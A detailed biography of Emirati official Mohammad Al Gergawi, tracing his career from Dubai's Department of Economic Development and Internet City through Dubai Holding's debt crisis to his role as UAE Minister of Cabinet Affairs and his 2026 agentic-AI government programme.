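# Mohammad Al Gergawi: a professional biography, from Dubai Holding to UAE Minister of Cabinet Affairs

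## Education and early career in Dubai's government

Mohammad Abdullah Al Gergawi (born in Dubai in 1963) is an Emirati official who has been Minister of Cabinet Affairs of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) since 2006. The UAE Cabinet's official biography, *His Excellency Mohammad bin Abdullah Al Gergawi*, also lists him as chairman of Dubai's Executive Office, chairman of the World Government Summit (an annual meeting in Dubai, now called the World Governments Summit) and managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation, a Dubai government body for future-oriented projects. He headed the investment group Dubai Holding from its founding in 2004 until, as Fortune (2017) reported, he resigned to work full-time for the federal government.

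Some of these offices are federal and others belong to Dubai. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruler. A federal cabinet under a prime minister handles defence, foreign affairs and coordination between the emirates, while Dubai's government retains broad powers over its own laws, courts and security. In practice the ruler of Dubai is also the federal prime minister, although the constitution does not require this, so an official he trusts can hold posts in both governments.

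Until January 2006 that man was Sheikh Maktoum bin Rashid Al Maktoum. His younger brother, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, then took over both of his offices. Sheikh Mohammed had been crown prince of Dubai since 1995 and was also the UAE's defence minister. Although Dubai's laws from the years of Al Gergawi's rise carry Sheikh Maktoum's name, most of the projects Al Gergawi worked on were Sheikh Mohammed's.

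### Schooling and first posts

Al Gergawi went to school in Dubai and studied business in Michigan. The source for Michigan is the Dubai Technology, Electronic Commerce and Media Free Zone Authority's *Professional Profile* (September 2000), a one-page career summary filed with ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. Later biographies are vaguer about where he studied. The World Economic Forum's *Mohammad Abdullah Al Gergawi*, which reads like an official text, lists only a bachelor's degree from the United States and adds that he played volleyball for the UAE.

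The 2000 profile is the best guide to his early posts because it dates from that period, although the authority he ran at the time issued it. According to the profile, he had worked in government for 13 years, so he started in about 1987, aged 23 or 24. He worked first for the federal Ministry of Finance, then for Dubai Municipality (the city administration), then for Dubai's Department of Economic Development, and by 2000 he was director general of the free zone authority. His reputation begins at the Department of Economic Development. The profile gives no dates or job titles for his posts at the ministry and the municipality, and none of the projects it credits to him clearly belongs to either.

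In 2024, Al Gergawi told graduating students at Georgetown University how he rose at the department, as the university's business school recounts in *His Excellency Mohammad Al Gergawi Encourages Graduates to Lead with Empathy*. As a manager there, he helped an elderly man with some paperwork. The man was a secret shopper sent by Sheikh Mohammed to test the service, and Sheikh Mohammed later made Al Gergawi the department's deputy director general. The National, summarising a book on Sheikh Mohammed by a Dr Jarrar, describes a slower rise. The shopper's glowing report was one of several good accounts of the young official, and Sheikh Mohammed followed his progress. A few years later, a private firm offered to triple Al Gergawi's salary and he resigned, but Sheikh Mohammed personally offered him a big promotion to stay. The two versions are compatible, and the promotion may well have been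 the deputy director generalship. However, one version comes from Al Gergawi himself and the other from an admiring book about his patron.

His projects at the department are better documented. The first was the Dubai Quality Award of 1994, a prize meant to raise standards in private companies. The department first based it on the Malcolm Baldrige award, the American national prize for quality management, and it later followed the European EFQM model, according to the case study *Quality Award and Certifications*. Companies can win at three levels: an appreciation award, the Quality Award itself and a gold category. The Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid honors the founders of Dubai Quality Program* (2014) names Al Gergawi as the programme's first coordinator. He also oversaw a counterpart for government departments, the Dubai Government Excellence Program, in 1997, according to the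 World Economic Forum biography.

Sheikh Mohammed launched the larger Dubai Shopping Festival in August 1995, and its first edition ended in March 1996. Al Gergawi was coordinator-general, according to the Gulf News article *How Dubai Shopping Festival has grown through the years*, which draws on the memories of Avi Bhojani, an advertising executive who helped design the festival. At the time, Dubai attracted traders more than families, and each shop could hold only two sales a year, each lasting no more than two weeks. The organisers modelled the festival on the Great Singapore Sale and started with no budget. They persuaded gold merchants, whose margins were too thin for ordinary discounts, to form a group and run their own promotions. The government enlarged the market by letting foreign residents of any income sponsor relatives and friends on special one-month visas. The target was 1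 billion dirhams (AED), about $270 million, in retail and service sales. The festival closed with AED 2.15 billion in sales and 1.6 million visitors.

Those numbers come from an organiser, and nobody can say how much of the spending would have happened without the festival. Al Gergawi also shares credit for the festival with others. Sheikh Ahmed bin Saeed Al Maktoum, the chairman of Emirates airline, chaired the committee above him, and Mohamed Alabbar, then head of the Department of Economic Development, sat on it. Bhojani called the festival "collective thinking" and denied that it was one man's work. The 2000 profile, by contrast, credits Al Gergawi with the "orchestration and development" of the Quality Award, the festival, its summer counterpart and the Dubai Press Club. By then he also sat on the board of Emaar Properties, the property developer that Alabbar chaired, and was secretary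 general of the UAE's federation of disabled athletes.

### Dubai Internet City and the free zone

Sheikh Mohammed announced Dubai Internet City on 29 October 1999, the day before the opening of Gitex, Dubai's annual technology fair. *Dubai Aims to Become E-Business Zone* (Hameed, 1999) described a business district with an internet university, a research centre and a science park. The first phase was to cost AED 735 million ($200 million) and take a year.

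Three months later, on 31 January, Sheikh Maktoum, as ruler, provided the legal basis by issuing the Government of Dubai's *Law No.1 Of 2000 Of The Emirate Of Dubai* (2000). It created a free zone, an area with its own business rules, and an authority to run it. Federal company law at the time reserved a majority stake in most firms for Emirati owners, but a company inside the zone could have a foreigner as its sole shareholder. For a renewable term of 50 years, tenants and their staff were exempt from tax on their work there and could send capital, profits and wages abroad without restriction. Tenants could hire almost anyone and were guaranteed against nationalisation, and products they brought into the zone were exempt from customs duty unless they went on into Dubai proper. The law also freed tenants from the rules of Dubai Municipality and the Department of Economic Development, both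 of which had employed Al Gergawi.

Under this law, the ruler appoints a chairman and a director general to lead the authority. The chairman supervises the zone and issues its regulations. The director general administers it under the chairman, represents it to outsiders and may impose civil penalties on offenders. Al Gergawi was director general. He also chaired Dubai Internet City, the first district in the zone, which was a separate post from chairman of the authority.

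He left the day-to-day running of the district to others. In a Gulf News report of August 2000, reproduced in the authority's *Professional Profile* of Ahmad bin Bayat (2000), Al Gergawi explained the choice of bin Bayat, a former executive of the telephone company Etisalat, as the district's chief executive. Saeed Al Muntafiq joined in December 1999 to compile the strategy, according to the authority's *Professional Profile* of him (2000). Al Gergawi's job, then, was to build the organisation and pick the people. That fits a remark in his own profile that one can judge a project only if it "runs smoothly without the initiator at the helm".

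The district opened on 28 October 2000, a day short of a year after the announcement. Al Bawaba reported in *Dubai Internet City officially opened* (2000) that more than 190 companies had registered and that the managers expected 3,000 people to be working there within two months. Sheikh Mohammed compared the project to his father's dredging of Dubai Creek, which had made the town a trading port. The federal finance minister said that each foreign company would need a study of the value it was likely to add to the local economy before it could enter.

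Ten months later, reviews were mixed. Reuters' *Internet city designed to lure international and regional technology firms* (2001) called the district the most successful centre of its kind in the region and said it had attracted firms including Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and Cisco. Some businessmen dismissed it as a government whim, others as a property scheme. Officials admitted to early problems caused by building so fast. Joseph Hanania, who ran Compaq's Middle East business from another free zone, thought the district was an excellent first step but said the real test was whether it would produce software and services useful to the region.

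By October 2024 the district had more than 4,000 business customers and more than 31,000 people working there, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Internet City marks 25 years of empowering regional digital economy*. Tenants include Google, Amazon and Huawei, and the site has 19 research and innovation centres, which partly meets Hanania's test. The property critics were also partly right, since the district belongs to TECOM Group, which operates ten such business parks and had invested more than AED 1.9 billion over two years in acquiring and building offices there.

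The Dubai Media Office's later release, *New study reveals Dubai Internet City's AED 100 billion impact*, repeats the customer and staff counts and adds that the district contributed AED 100 billion (about $27 billion) to Dubai's economy over 15 years. The study was done "in partnership with Accenture", the consulting firm. The release does not say who commissioned it, but it quotes only the TECOM executive who manages the district. The customer and staff counts came out through TECOM, the district's landlord, before the study, so they are better treated as TECOM's figures than as Accenture's findings.

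Dubai Media City, the second district in the zone, applied the same terms to broadcasters, publishers and advertising agencies. Sheikh Mohammed launched it on 4 November 2000, and it opened in 2001. Al Muntafiq, the strategist of Internet City, was its chief executive. Free expression was as much a selling point as the fiscal terms. *The Dubai Digital Broadcasting Miracle*, published in Arab Media & Society, quoted a promise of "freedom of expression and no censorship", aimed at Arab satellite channels that had settled in London and Rome to escape control at home. In the same speech, Sheikh Mohammed qualified the promise by asking the media to use their freedom responsibly and within the local social and cultural context. The free zone law does not guarantee free expression, and it bars from the zone any product or service that Dubai or federal law prohibits. Industry experts at the time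 worried more about a shortage of talent. Al Muntafiq replied that Dubai lay midway between India and Egypt and could draw talent from both at a fraction of the cost in developed economies.

### A conflicting biography

A later biography of Al Gergawi instead places him at the Dubai World Trade Centre in 1994 and then at the Dubai Chamber of Commerce until 2004. The two accounts cannot both be right, because he could not have been a Chamber executive until 2004 while running a free zone authority from 2000.

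The evidence strongly favours the September 2000 profile. The August 2000 Gulf News report also calls him director general of the authority. The Dubai government names him as the first coordinator of the quality programme in 1994, and Bhojani, who worked with him, remembers him as coordinator-general of the festival in 1995 and 1996. The Department of Economic Development ran the quality award, and the department's head sat on the festival's committee. There is no comparable evidence for the Trade Centre or the Chamber.

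The mistake probably comes from confusing Mohammad with another official, Fahad Al Gergawi, who did have that career. According to International Finance's *H.E. Fahad Al Gergawi*, he started in the exhibition department of the World Trade Centre in 1994, moved to the Chamber a year later and stayed until 2004. A report from the state news agency WAM, carried by Aletihad, confirms that he held a senior post at the Chamber. The two men are easy to mix up because Fahad worked for a Dubai Holding company from 2004 to 2008, while Mohammad headed the group, and then led an agency inside the Department of Economic Development, Mohammad's old employer. Their degrees differ, though, as Fahad studied communications at UAE University. The Trade Centre and the Chamber are therefore best left out of a biography of the minister.

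The 2000 profile is still promotional, and its list of achievements needs checking against accounts like Bhojani's. It is reliable, though, on which posts he held and in what order.

### The Executive Office and the Executive Council

After his time at the free zone, Al Gergawi chaired the Dubai Development and Investment Authority, whose projects and companies passed to Dubai Holding in 2004, as the business magazine MEED notes in *Mohamed al-Gergawi*. In the same period he took posts in two bodies at the centre of Dubai's government whose names differ by one word.

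The Executive Office, which Al Gergawi chaired as of June 2025, serves Sheikh Mohammed personally. It marked its 25th anniversary that month, so it dates from about 2000, when Sheikh Mohammed was still crown prince. According to the Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends event to mark 25th anniversary of Executive Office* (2025), it carries out studies for him, proposes development projects, follows up on those he starts and reports to him on Dubai's performance.

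The Executive Council directs Dubai's government departments. Sheikh Maktoum created it by decree on 25 February 2003, and one of its first functions was to approve oil and gas agreements, as MEES, an energy newsletter, reported in *New Dubai Executive Council Will Approve Oil Agreements* (2003). Its members are mostly department heads. A Khaleej Times report from about June 2005 lists, among others, the police commander, the attorney general and the directors of the Municipality and of the electricity and water authority. Today the Council sets public policy and the government's general financial policy, and it approves the creation or restructuring of government bodies before the ruler does, according to the Government of Dubai's *The Executive Council*. Al Gergawi is not among the current members listed there.

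The Office might, for example, study and propose a new business district for Sheikh Mohammed, while the Council would decide whether a department should merge with another and send the plan to the ruler. The anniversary release describes the Council as operating "within" the Office, but the Council has its own law, chairman and secretariat. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues Law on The Executive Council of Dubai* describes the current version of the law, from 2023, under which the secretary general leads a staff that prepares Dubai's strategic plan and comments on draft laws.

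On 10 September 2006 Sheikh Mohammed, by then ruler, issued a decree making Al Gergawi chairman of the Executive Office, as Khaleej Times reported in *Gergawi appointed Chairman of Executive Office* (2006). The same decree made Ahmed bin Bayat, Al Gergawi's former chief executive at Internet City, secretary general of the Executive Council. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the ruler's son, also became the Council's chairman that month, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed marks 20 years leading The Executive Council of Dubai*.

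The usual dates for Al Gergawi's term as the Council's secretary general are 2003 to 2006, though the first year is an inference. The World Economic Forum biography lists the post among his former ones without giving years. The dates fit the other evidence, since the Council did not exist before February 2003 and bin Bayat held the job from September 2006. MEED's profile, which mentions Al Gergawi's 2004 appointment at Dubai Holding, still calls him secretary general in a copy dated June 2008, but that title was almost two years out of date by then.

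## Dubai Holding and its chairmanship, 2004–2017

### From development authority to company

In October 2004 Sheikh Mohammed put Al Gergawi at the head of a new company, Dubai Holding, which took over the projects of Al Gergawi's Dubai Development and Investment Authority (DDIA). The company said it would manage large projects "created over the past five years" and find new ones (Dubai Holding, 2004). Its first list of projects included Dubai Internet City, Dubai Media City, Dubai Healthcare City, the Jumeirah Beach Residence towers and Dubailand, a planned leisure district costing AED 20 billion ($5.4 billion).

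The new company also clarified who ran Dubai's big developments. According to MEED's *Holding company for metropolis* (2004), most of them now came under two men. Al Gergawi led Dubai Holding, while Sultan Ahmed bin Sulayem, head of the developer Nakheel, kept the artificial Palm islands and the Jebel Ali free zone. Mohamed Alabbar still ran Emaar. The launch surprised some of the people it affected, and a source at one of the main projects told MEED that nobody had yet circulated the details.

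The DDIA still existed in December 2005, when its director general was Saeed Al Muntafiq, the former strategist of Internet City. That month Al Gergawi also made him chief executive of Tatweer, a new subsidiary for energy, tourism, industry and healthcare (Dubai Holding, 2005).

By 2009 the group had an operating side and an investing side. Dubai Holding Commercial Operations Group (DHCOG) ran the Jumeirah hotels, including the Burj Al Arab, and the TECOM business parks, which had grown out of Al Gergawi's free zone. It also owned Dubai Properties, the developer of the Business Bay district, and a minority stake in the telephone company du. On the investing side, Dubai International Capital bought into foreign companies such as the British hotel chain Travelodge, and Dubai Group handled financial services.

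Accounts differ on whether Al Gergawi began as chief executive or chairman. The launch statement and MEED's profile call him chief executive officer. By December 2005 the company called him executive chairman. In March 2009 he announced, as chairman, that Ahmad bin Bayat would be chief executive, a position The National described as newly created. Al Gergawi therefore headed Dubai Holding from 2004 to 2017, but he was not its chairman throughout.

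### Who owned it

Fortune's *Dubai Holding Chairman Resigns to Focus on Government Role* (2017), a Reuters report, calls the group the investment vehicle of Dubai's ruler. Other reports call it state-owned, and TradeArabia's *Dubai Holding unit mulls asset sale after big loss* (2010), also from Reuters, uses both descriptions.

The best evidence comes from credit-rating agencies, which had to work out who backed the debt. Fitch Ratings (2010) reported that Sheikh Mohammed effectively owned 97.4% of DHCOG, which was the main operating unit, not the parent company. Fitch did not identify the other owners. It noted that the Dubai government had given DHCOG land for development, and it expected the government to keep providing cash and land. Moody's (2009) classed DHCOG as a "government-related issuer", alongside Dubai's electricity and water authority. Both press descriptions are thus partly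 right, because the main business belonged almost entirely to the ruler but carried out the government's development plans.

Dubai Holding's ownership is still unclear. The Government of Dubai's October 2025 bond prospectus lists the company under principal investments but gives no ownership share for it, though it does for many other companies.

Dubai has two other large holding groups that are easy to confuse with Dubai Holding. The Investment Corporation of Dubai (ICD), founded in May 2006, belongs wholly to the Dubai government and holds the government's stakes in established businesses such as Emirates airline and the bank Emirates NBD. Dubai World, also founded in 2006, is a state-owned group that includes the ports operator DP World and controlled Nakheel at the time of the crisis. Al Gergawi headed neither group, although he sat on ICD's board until November 2009.

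The distinction mattered to lenders because the Dubai government did not accept responsibility for Dubai Holding's debts. In a 2009 prospectus, the government accepted responsibility for $21.9 billion of debt, including ICD's loans, MEED reported. The investment bank EFG-Hermes put the total owed by the government and its related companies, including Dubai Holding, at $84.7 billion.

### The debt crisis

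State-linked companies in Dubai, including Dubai Group, borrowed heavily from banks between 2006 and 2008 to buy other businesses, according to The Peninsula's *Dubai Group signs $10bn debt restructuring deal* (2014). Credit then became scarce, and home prices in Dubai fell by about half from their peak. DHCOG was badly exposed because it depended on selling land and buildings.

The group began to reorganise in 2009. Bin Bayat took over as chief executive in March, and in the summer the group announced separate divisions for property, business parks, investments and hotels. It folded two of its developers, Sama Dubai and Tatweer, into Dubai Properties. A merger of all three with Emaar was under discussion in June, but Dubai Properties stayed in the group.

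On 25 November 2009 Dubai World asked its creditors for a six-month pause in repayments. The head of Dubai's finance department then said the government had never intended to guarantee Dubai World's debts, and investors questioned whether the same was true of Dubai Holding's. Moody's cut DHCOG's rating from Baa1 to Ba2 the next day. A week later Fitch cut its rating from BBB to BB, citing uncertainty about government support (Jamaica Observer, *Fitch downgrades Dubai Holding Commercial Group*, 2009). Both cuts took the company from investment grade to junk.

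A third agency, Standard & Poor's (S&P), stopped counting on government support altogether and lowered its rating to B in January 2010. DHCOG responded by dropping the agency, and Dubai Holding (2010) accused it of factual errors and a "lack of understanding" of the company's relationship with the government. MEES's *Rating Withdrawn On Dubai Company* (2010) reports that S&P complained of a lack of information. Fitch's next report supports S&P on this point. In February Fitch cut DHCOG again, to B+, because it still lacked substantive information on the government's ability to help. It estimated that the company's net debt had risen from 6.7 times its annual operating earnings in 2008 to about 13 times, and that the company needed another AED 11 billion to finish existing projects.

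DHCOG published its 2009 results on 1 June 2010, a month late. It had lost AED 23.56 billion ($6.4 billion), after a profit of about AED 10 billion the year before. Most of the loss, AED 22.5 billion, came from writing down assets, mainly property. Revenue fell 28% to AED 9.5 billion. According to The National's *Property loss hits Dubai Holding*, Dubai's stock market closed 3.1% lower that day, although a Moody's analyst said that a sizeable write-down had been expected and that a financial restructuring would have worried him more.

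Bin Bayat, not Al Gergawi, explained the results to the public. He blamed falling land sales and delayed handovers of buildings, and said there was "no need to restructure outstanding debt" because the banks were discussing an extension on commercial terms. That was a fair forecast for DHCOG, though its position was tighter than this suggests. MEED reported that the company had breached two of the three financial conditions on a $1 billion loan facility, of which it had drawn $555 million, and avoided default because the banks waived their rights. After DHCOG reached a new agreement with the banks in December 2010, Moody's cut the rating on its bonds, concerned that the deal put the banks ahead of bondholders. The last bond, for £500 million, fell due in February 2017. The group said it would repay the bond in full from its own resources and would then have no public debt, according to Emirates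 24/7's *Dubai Holding to repay GBP500m bond as due and from internal resources*.

The investment side fared worse. Dubai International Capital asked for a three-month delay in May 2010 and needed about two years to reach a final deal on $2.5 billion of debt. Creditors gave it five more years to repay $2.15 billion and three for the rest, according to Euromoney.

Dubai Group's restructuring was larger and more hostile. It covered about $6 billion owed to banks and $4 billion owed within the wider group. Royal Bank of Scotland, Commerzbank and Standard Bank were among the lenders that went to court. Four banks later dropped their lawsuit and accepted 18.5 cents for each dollar owed, according to MEED. The final agreement came in January 2014, after three years of talks. It gave Dubai Group until the end of 2016 to repay fully secured loans and until the end of 2024 to repay the rest, and it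 ranked the $4 billion owed within the group below the banks' claims.

### Removal from the ICD board

On 19 November 2009, six days before Dubai World's announcement, Sheikh Mohammed reshuffled the board of ICD, removing Al Gergawi, Alabbar and bin Sulayem. The new board consisted of Sheikh Mohammed, two of his sons, his uncle Sheikh Ahmed bin Saeed and two senior officials.

The decree removing Al Gergawi gave no reason, according to Business Recorder's *Dubai reshuffles board of state investment unit* (2009). Official language about improving performance came from a separate decree, issued the next day, that replaced the governor of Dubai's financial centre, so it is not evidence of why Al Gergawi was removed. The NZ Herald nevertheless presented the changes together as a downgrading of the men behind the building boom. Al Gergawi did not respond to its interview request.

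Two analysts quoted in the same article were more cautious about blame. Tristan Cooper of Moody's said it was difficult to read much into the changes. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a US think tank, thought the men were partly scapegoats. He said Sheikh Mohammed had given them money and authority to expand Dubai, and "they were obeying orders".

Henderson's view fits later events. Bin Sulayem had to hand over the chairmanship of Dubai World to Sheikh Ahmed, but Al Gergawi stayed at the head of Dubai Holding for another seven years and remained in the federal cabinet. If the ruler held him chiefly responsible for Dubai Holding's debts, it was odd to remove him from a different company and leave him in charge of that one. Al Gergawi held the top post throughout the borrowing boom, so he shares responsibility for the group's overall direction, but none of these accounts links a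 particular loan or acquisition to him.

### A minister at the head of a company

From 2006 Al Gergawi was simultaneously a federal minister, chairman of the ruler's Executive Office and head of Dubai Holding. The argument for this arrangement is that Dubai used companies to carry out policy. Fortune describes him as one of a small group of executives whom Sheikh Mohammed chose to develop the economy through state-linked companies. Someone who knew the ruler's plans and controlled a developer could get a new district built quickly. In *United Arab Emirates* (2016), the International Monetary Fund called government-related companies a major source of growth but warned that they posed "significant fiscal and financial risks".

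The crisis weakens the argument about coordination. Giving several offices to one man may have helped his own projects, but it did not stop the competing groups run by Dubai's trusted executives from building too many homes for the same market. In November 2009, Cooper mainly asked for more transparency and better coordination between the state-run companies.

The conflict of interest was greatest within Dubai. As chairman of the Executive Office, Al Gergawi could recommend a project to Sheikh Mohammed, and as head of Dubai Holding he could have the company build it, sometimes on land the government had given. Sheikh Mohammed had the same conflict on a larger scale, since he headed the government that gave the land and owned nearly all of the unit that received it.

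His federal post raised a narrower concern, since the rescue of Dubai was partly a federal matter but land there was not. In February 2009 the UAE central bank, a federal institution, bought $10 billion of Dubai government bonds meant to support important companies in the emirate. Al Gergawi was then a member of the federal cabinet while running Dubai Holding, one of the indebted groups. There is no evidence that he influenced the bond purchase or used either public office to favour Dubai Holding improperly, but outsiders had little means of checking, especially when rating agencies could not get basic information about the group's government support.

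Dubai has since tightened control of borrowing. According to the 2025 prospectus, the emirate's Debt Management Office has approval procedures for loans and guarantees taken on by government-related companies. These procedures address the financial risk that the IMF described, but not whether an official should also run a company.

### Resignation and succession

Al Gergawi resigned as chairman of Dubai Holding on 25 February 2017. Gulf News' *Shaikh Mohammad appoints new chair of Dubai Holding* reported that he said he was leaving to dedicate himself to his "calling in government for the foreseeable future". Sheikh Mohammed approved the resignation and praised his performance as exceptional. No reporting from the time gives a different reason, and the company's finances did not obviously force him out.

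By then the group had a portfolio of about $35 billion in more than 20 countries. On the day he resigned, it announced a 2016 net profit of AED 6.32 billion ($1.7 billion), up 8%, on revenue of AED 16.84 billion, up 16%. Those figures cover only DHCOG and exclude the investment arms where creditors had taken the worst losses. Fortune judged that most of the business districts he had established had continued to thrive through the crisis. It also noted an IMF warning that $51.6 billion of debt across Dubai would fall due between 2016 and 2018 and could become a problem if property prices fell again.

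Several newspapers credited Al Gergawi with 18 years at Dubai Holding, which was only 12 years old. They did not explain the figure, but it is probably the age of his first business district. In Fahy's *Al Gergawi to leave Dubai Holding post*, he recalled starting with 20 employees, second-hand furniture in rented offices and a loan of AED 200 million. At the dirham's fixed exchange rate, that is about $55 million, the same amount that Fortune says he persuaded a foreign bank to lend him for an office district on the outskirts of Dubai. The district was almost certainly Internet City. Counting from its announcement in October 1999 gives 17 years and a few months, or 18 years rounded up.

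Bin Bayat, by then vice chairman, and the chief executive, Fadel Al Ali, led the group for the next three weeks. In March Sheikh Mohammed appointed Abdulla Al Habbai chairman. Al Habbai also remained chairman of Meraas, a developer that MEED described as government-controlled. *Dubai holding CEO and vice chairman departed* (Al Sayegh, Arnold and Azhar, 2017) reported, citing unnamed sources, that both interim leaders had also left by 30 March. A spokesperson later told MEED that the two had decided to step down, and praised their work but gave no reason. Bin Bayat had worked with Al Gergawi since the early days of Internet City, so the group lost its founding leadership in about five weeks.

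Dubai Holding has grown since he left, and the 2025 prospectus puts its assets at AED 280 billion ($76 billion), more than twice the 2017 figure. Part of the growth came in 2024, when Sheikh Mohammed moved Nakheel into the group. This brought the Palm islands, which had stayed with bin Sulayem in 2004, under the same company as Al Gergawi's business parks.

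## Minister of Cabinet Affairs since 2006

### Appointment and title

Al Gergawi joined the federal cabinet in February 2006, about a month after Sheikh Mohammed became prime minister and while still running Dubai Holding. The country's leaders announced the new cabinet late on 9 February, according to a confidential cable from the U.S. Embassy in Abu Dhabi, *NEW UAE FEDERAL CABINET ANNOUNCED* (2006). Its members took their oath before the president on 11 February, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid and government members sworn in before President* (2006). The date of the oath is the better one for the start of his term. Arab News' *Another Woman Finds Place in New UAE Cabinet* (2006) confirms it, while only the cable gives the date of the announcement.

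He was first Minister of State for Cabinet Affairs, according to Gulf News' *New faces in Cabinet have proven track records*. A minister of state ranks below a full minister. He became a full minister in the reshuffle of 17 February 2008. Al Arabiya's *UAE reshuffles cabinet, doubles women to 4* reported the change as a promotion, and Khaleej Times' *Seven new faces in new UAE cabinet* (2008) lists him under the new title. His official biography calls him Minister of Cabinet Affairs since 2006, when he took on the job, although he did not receive that title until 2008.

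The post of cabinet affairs minister existed decades before the ministry. Otaiba Abdullah Al Otaiba became Minister of State for Cabinet Affairs in December 1973, according to Gulf News' *Cabinet reshuffled; Saif and Mansour become Deputy Prime Ministers*, and Saeed Al Ghaith still held the title in February 2005. The UAE Government's guide to the cabinet dates the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs to 2006 and ties its creation to Sheikh Mohammed's nomination as prime minister.

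### What the ministry does

Al Gergawi oversees the federal strategy and checks whether other ministers deliver it. His ministry works through two offices: the General Secretariat, which handles the cabinet's business, and the Prime Minister's Office, which advises the prime minister, the cabinet and Al Gergawi. Together they study questions assigned by the prime minister or the cabinet, follow up on decisions, recommend what each federal body should be responsible for and monitor the government's performance. From 2016 to 2020 Al Gergawi was also responsible for foresight, the study of possible futures.

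The emphasis on measurement dates from the cabinet's first meeting, on 20 February 2006. Sheikh Mohammed told ministries that they had full administrative and financial independence, and announced a new unit to draw up action plans and schedules for measuring performance, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid heads new Cabinet meeting* (2006). The unit complemented this independence, because a prime minister who gives ministries more freedom needs another way to find out what they are doing.

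The best-known targets of this kind belonged to UAE Vision 2021, a set of national goals for the federation's fiftieth anniversary. The government turned broad goals into numerical targets with deadlines, made a ministry responsible for each target and tracked the results through a system called Adaa (Arabic for "performance"). The 2026 AI project followed much the same steps.

Al Gergawi's power over other ministers has limits. Under the constitution, each minister is personally responsible for their ministry to the president and to the Federal Supreme Council, made up of the seven rulers. Al Gergawi can report that a ministry has missed a target, but its minister has to answer for it. The constitution also makes the cabinet's deliberations secret, so outsiders cannot tell which targets he proposed or resisted.

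### The separate minister for artificial intelligence

Omar Al Olama, not Al Gergawi, is the minister for AI. He became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in 2017, the first such minister in the world, and took on the digital economy and remote work in 2020. The two offices are easy to confuse because Al Olama also works in Al Gergawi's ministry. He has been director general of the Prime Minister's Office there since 2023, according to UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*.

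Al Gergawi leads the project to put AI into every ministry, and Al Olama runs only its technical side. This is probably because Al Gergawi's portfolio covers the working of the whole federal government, while Al Olama's covers AI and its economy.

### The ministerial council and its new name

Al Gergawi has also been deputy chairman of the Ministerial Development Council, according to a 2025 version of his UAE Cabinet biography. The council, formerly called the Ministerial Council for Services, reviews policies, laws and strategies submitted by federal bodies and makes recommendations to the cabinet. Its chairman is Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is a vice president, a deputy prime minister and a brother of the president.

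The Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development is the same body under a third name. It was still meeting as the Ministerial Development Council on 21 April 2026, as UAE Cabinet's *Ministerial Development Council reviews results of implementing government programmes, initiatives* (2026) shows. Sheikh Mohammed approved the new name a week later, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. Sheikh Mansour stayed as chairman, and the council became responsible for supervising plans to expand the use of AI across the federal government.

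The council continued most of its old business. Its November 2026 agenda included the labour market, energy, medicines and taxes as well as AI, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية» يستعرض مستجدات تنفيذ المبادرات الحكومية* (2026). An AI system was due to join the council and the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*.

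Al Gergawi is probably still deputy chairman. The renaming announcement mentions only the chairman, and later reports do not give Al Gergawi's title on the council. But renaming the council would not by itself end his appointment, and photographs in Al Bayan's *منصور بن زايد* (2026) show him at its 1 July meeting.

### The agentic AI project

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems plan and carry out chains of tasks rather than only answering questions, as a chatbot does. Sheikh Mansour oversees the project and Al Gergawi chairs the taskforce implementing it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Later official reports call Al Gergawi chairman of the project's Executive Committee or National Committee,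 which are almost certainly new names for the taskforce.

On 12 May, Al Gergawi told Sheikh Mohammed that his team had started to identify what the change to agentic AI would require (Dubai Protocol, *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, 2026). The next day, the ministerial council reviewed how ready the ministries were (Aletihad, *Mansour bin Zayed chairs Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development meeting*, 2026).

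On 20 May Al Gergawi presented the plan to more than 400 senior officials in Abu Dhabi. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026), a report from the state news agency WAM, gives its five tracks:

| Track | Leader | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and training | Ohood Al Roumi, Minister of State for Government Development and the Future | Train 80,000 federal employees as agentic AI experts |
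| AI technologies and data | Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications | Provide approved systems, guidelines and secure infrastructure |
| Operations and institutional support | Maryam Al Hammadi, Minister of State and Secretary General of the Cabinet | Move 50% of institutional operations, in areas such as finance, procurement and internal audit |
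| Strategy and governance | Huda Al Hashimi, Deputy Minister of Cabinet Affairs for Strategic Affairs | Make complex decisions ten times faster and improve their accuracy and quality by 100% |
| Government services | Mohammed bin Tuleiah, Assistant Minister of Cabinet Affairs for Government Knowledge Exchange | Move 50% of government services |

At least four of the five leaders work in Al Gergawi's ministry or the offices under it. That should make the project easier to coordinate, but it also means the ministry responsible for monitoring government performance is largely monitoring its own project. The council that reviews the project is only a partial check, because the council's chairman also oversees the project and Al Gergawi is probably the council's deputy chairman.

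Individual institutions soon adopted the national target. In June Al Gergawi's ministry presented a plan to convert 75% of its own operations, services and specialised functions, according to Aletihad's *New government work model strategic directive to realise leadership's vision* (2026). The plan has four stages: assessing readiness, building skills, piloting and launching specialised agents, and full rollout. The Presidential Court, which Sheikh Mansour heads, set the same percentage for its services.

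Sheikh Mohammed said the government would judge ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopted the new system. For other staff, the plan links training to promotions, appointments and performance reviews.

### Targets and results so far

Some of the targets are hard to take literally. The training track aims to give 80,000 employees the productive capacity of 800,000, a tenfold increase. In the same speech, Al Gergawi cited studies in which AI raised productivity by more than 40% in some sectors. A 40% gain for all 80,000 employees would give them the capacity of 112,000. The accuracy target is also a problem, because the share of correct decisions cannot double if it is already above half.

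The 50% target is more modest but still ambiguous. Sectors, services and operations are different things to count, and a small service could count as much as a large one. It is also unclear how much of a service an AI agent must handle before the service counts as converted.

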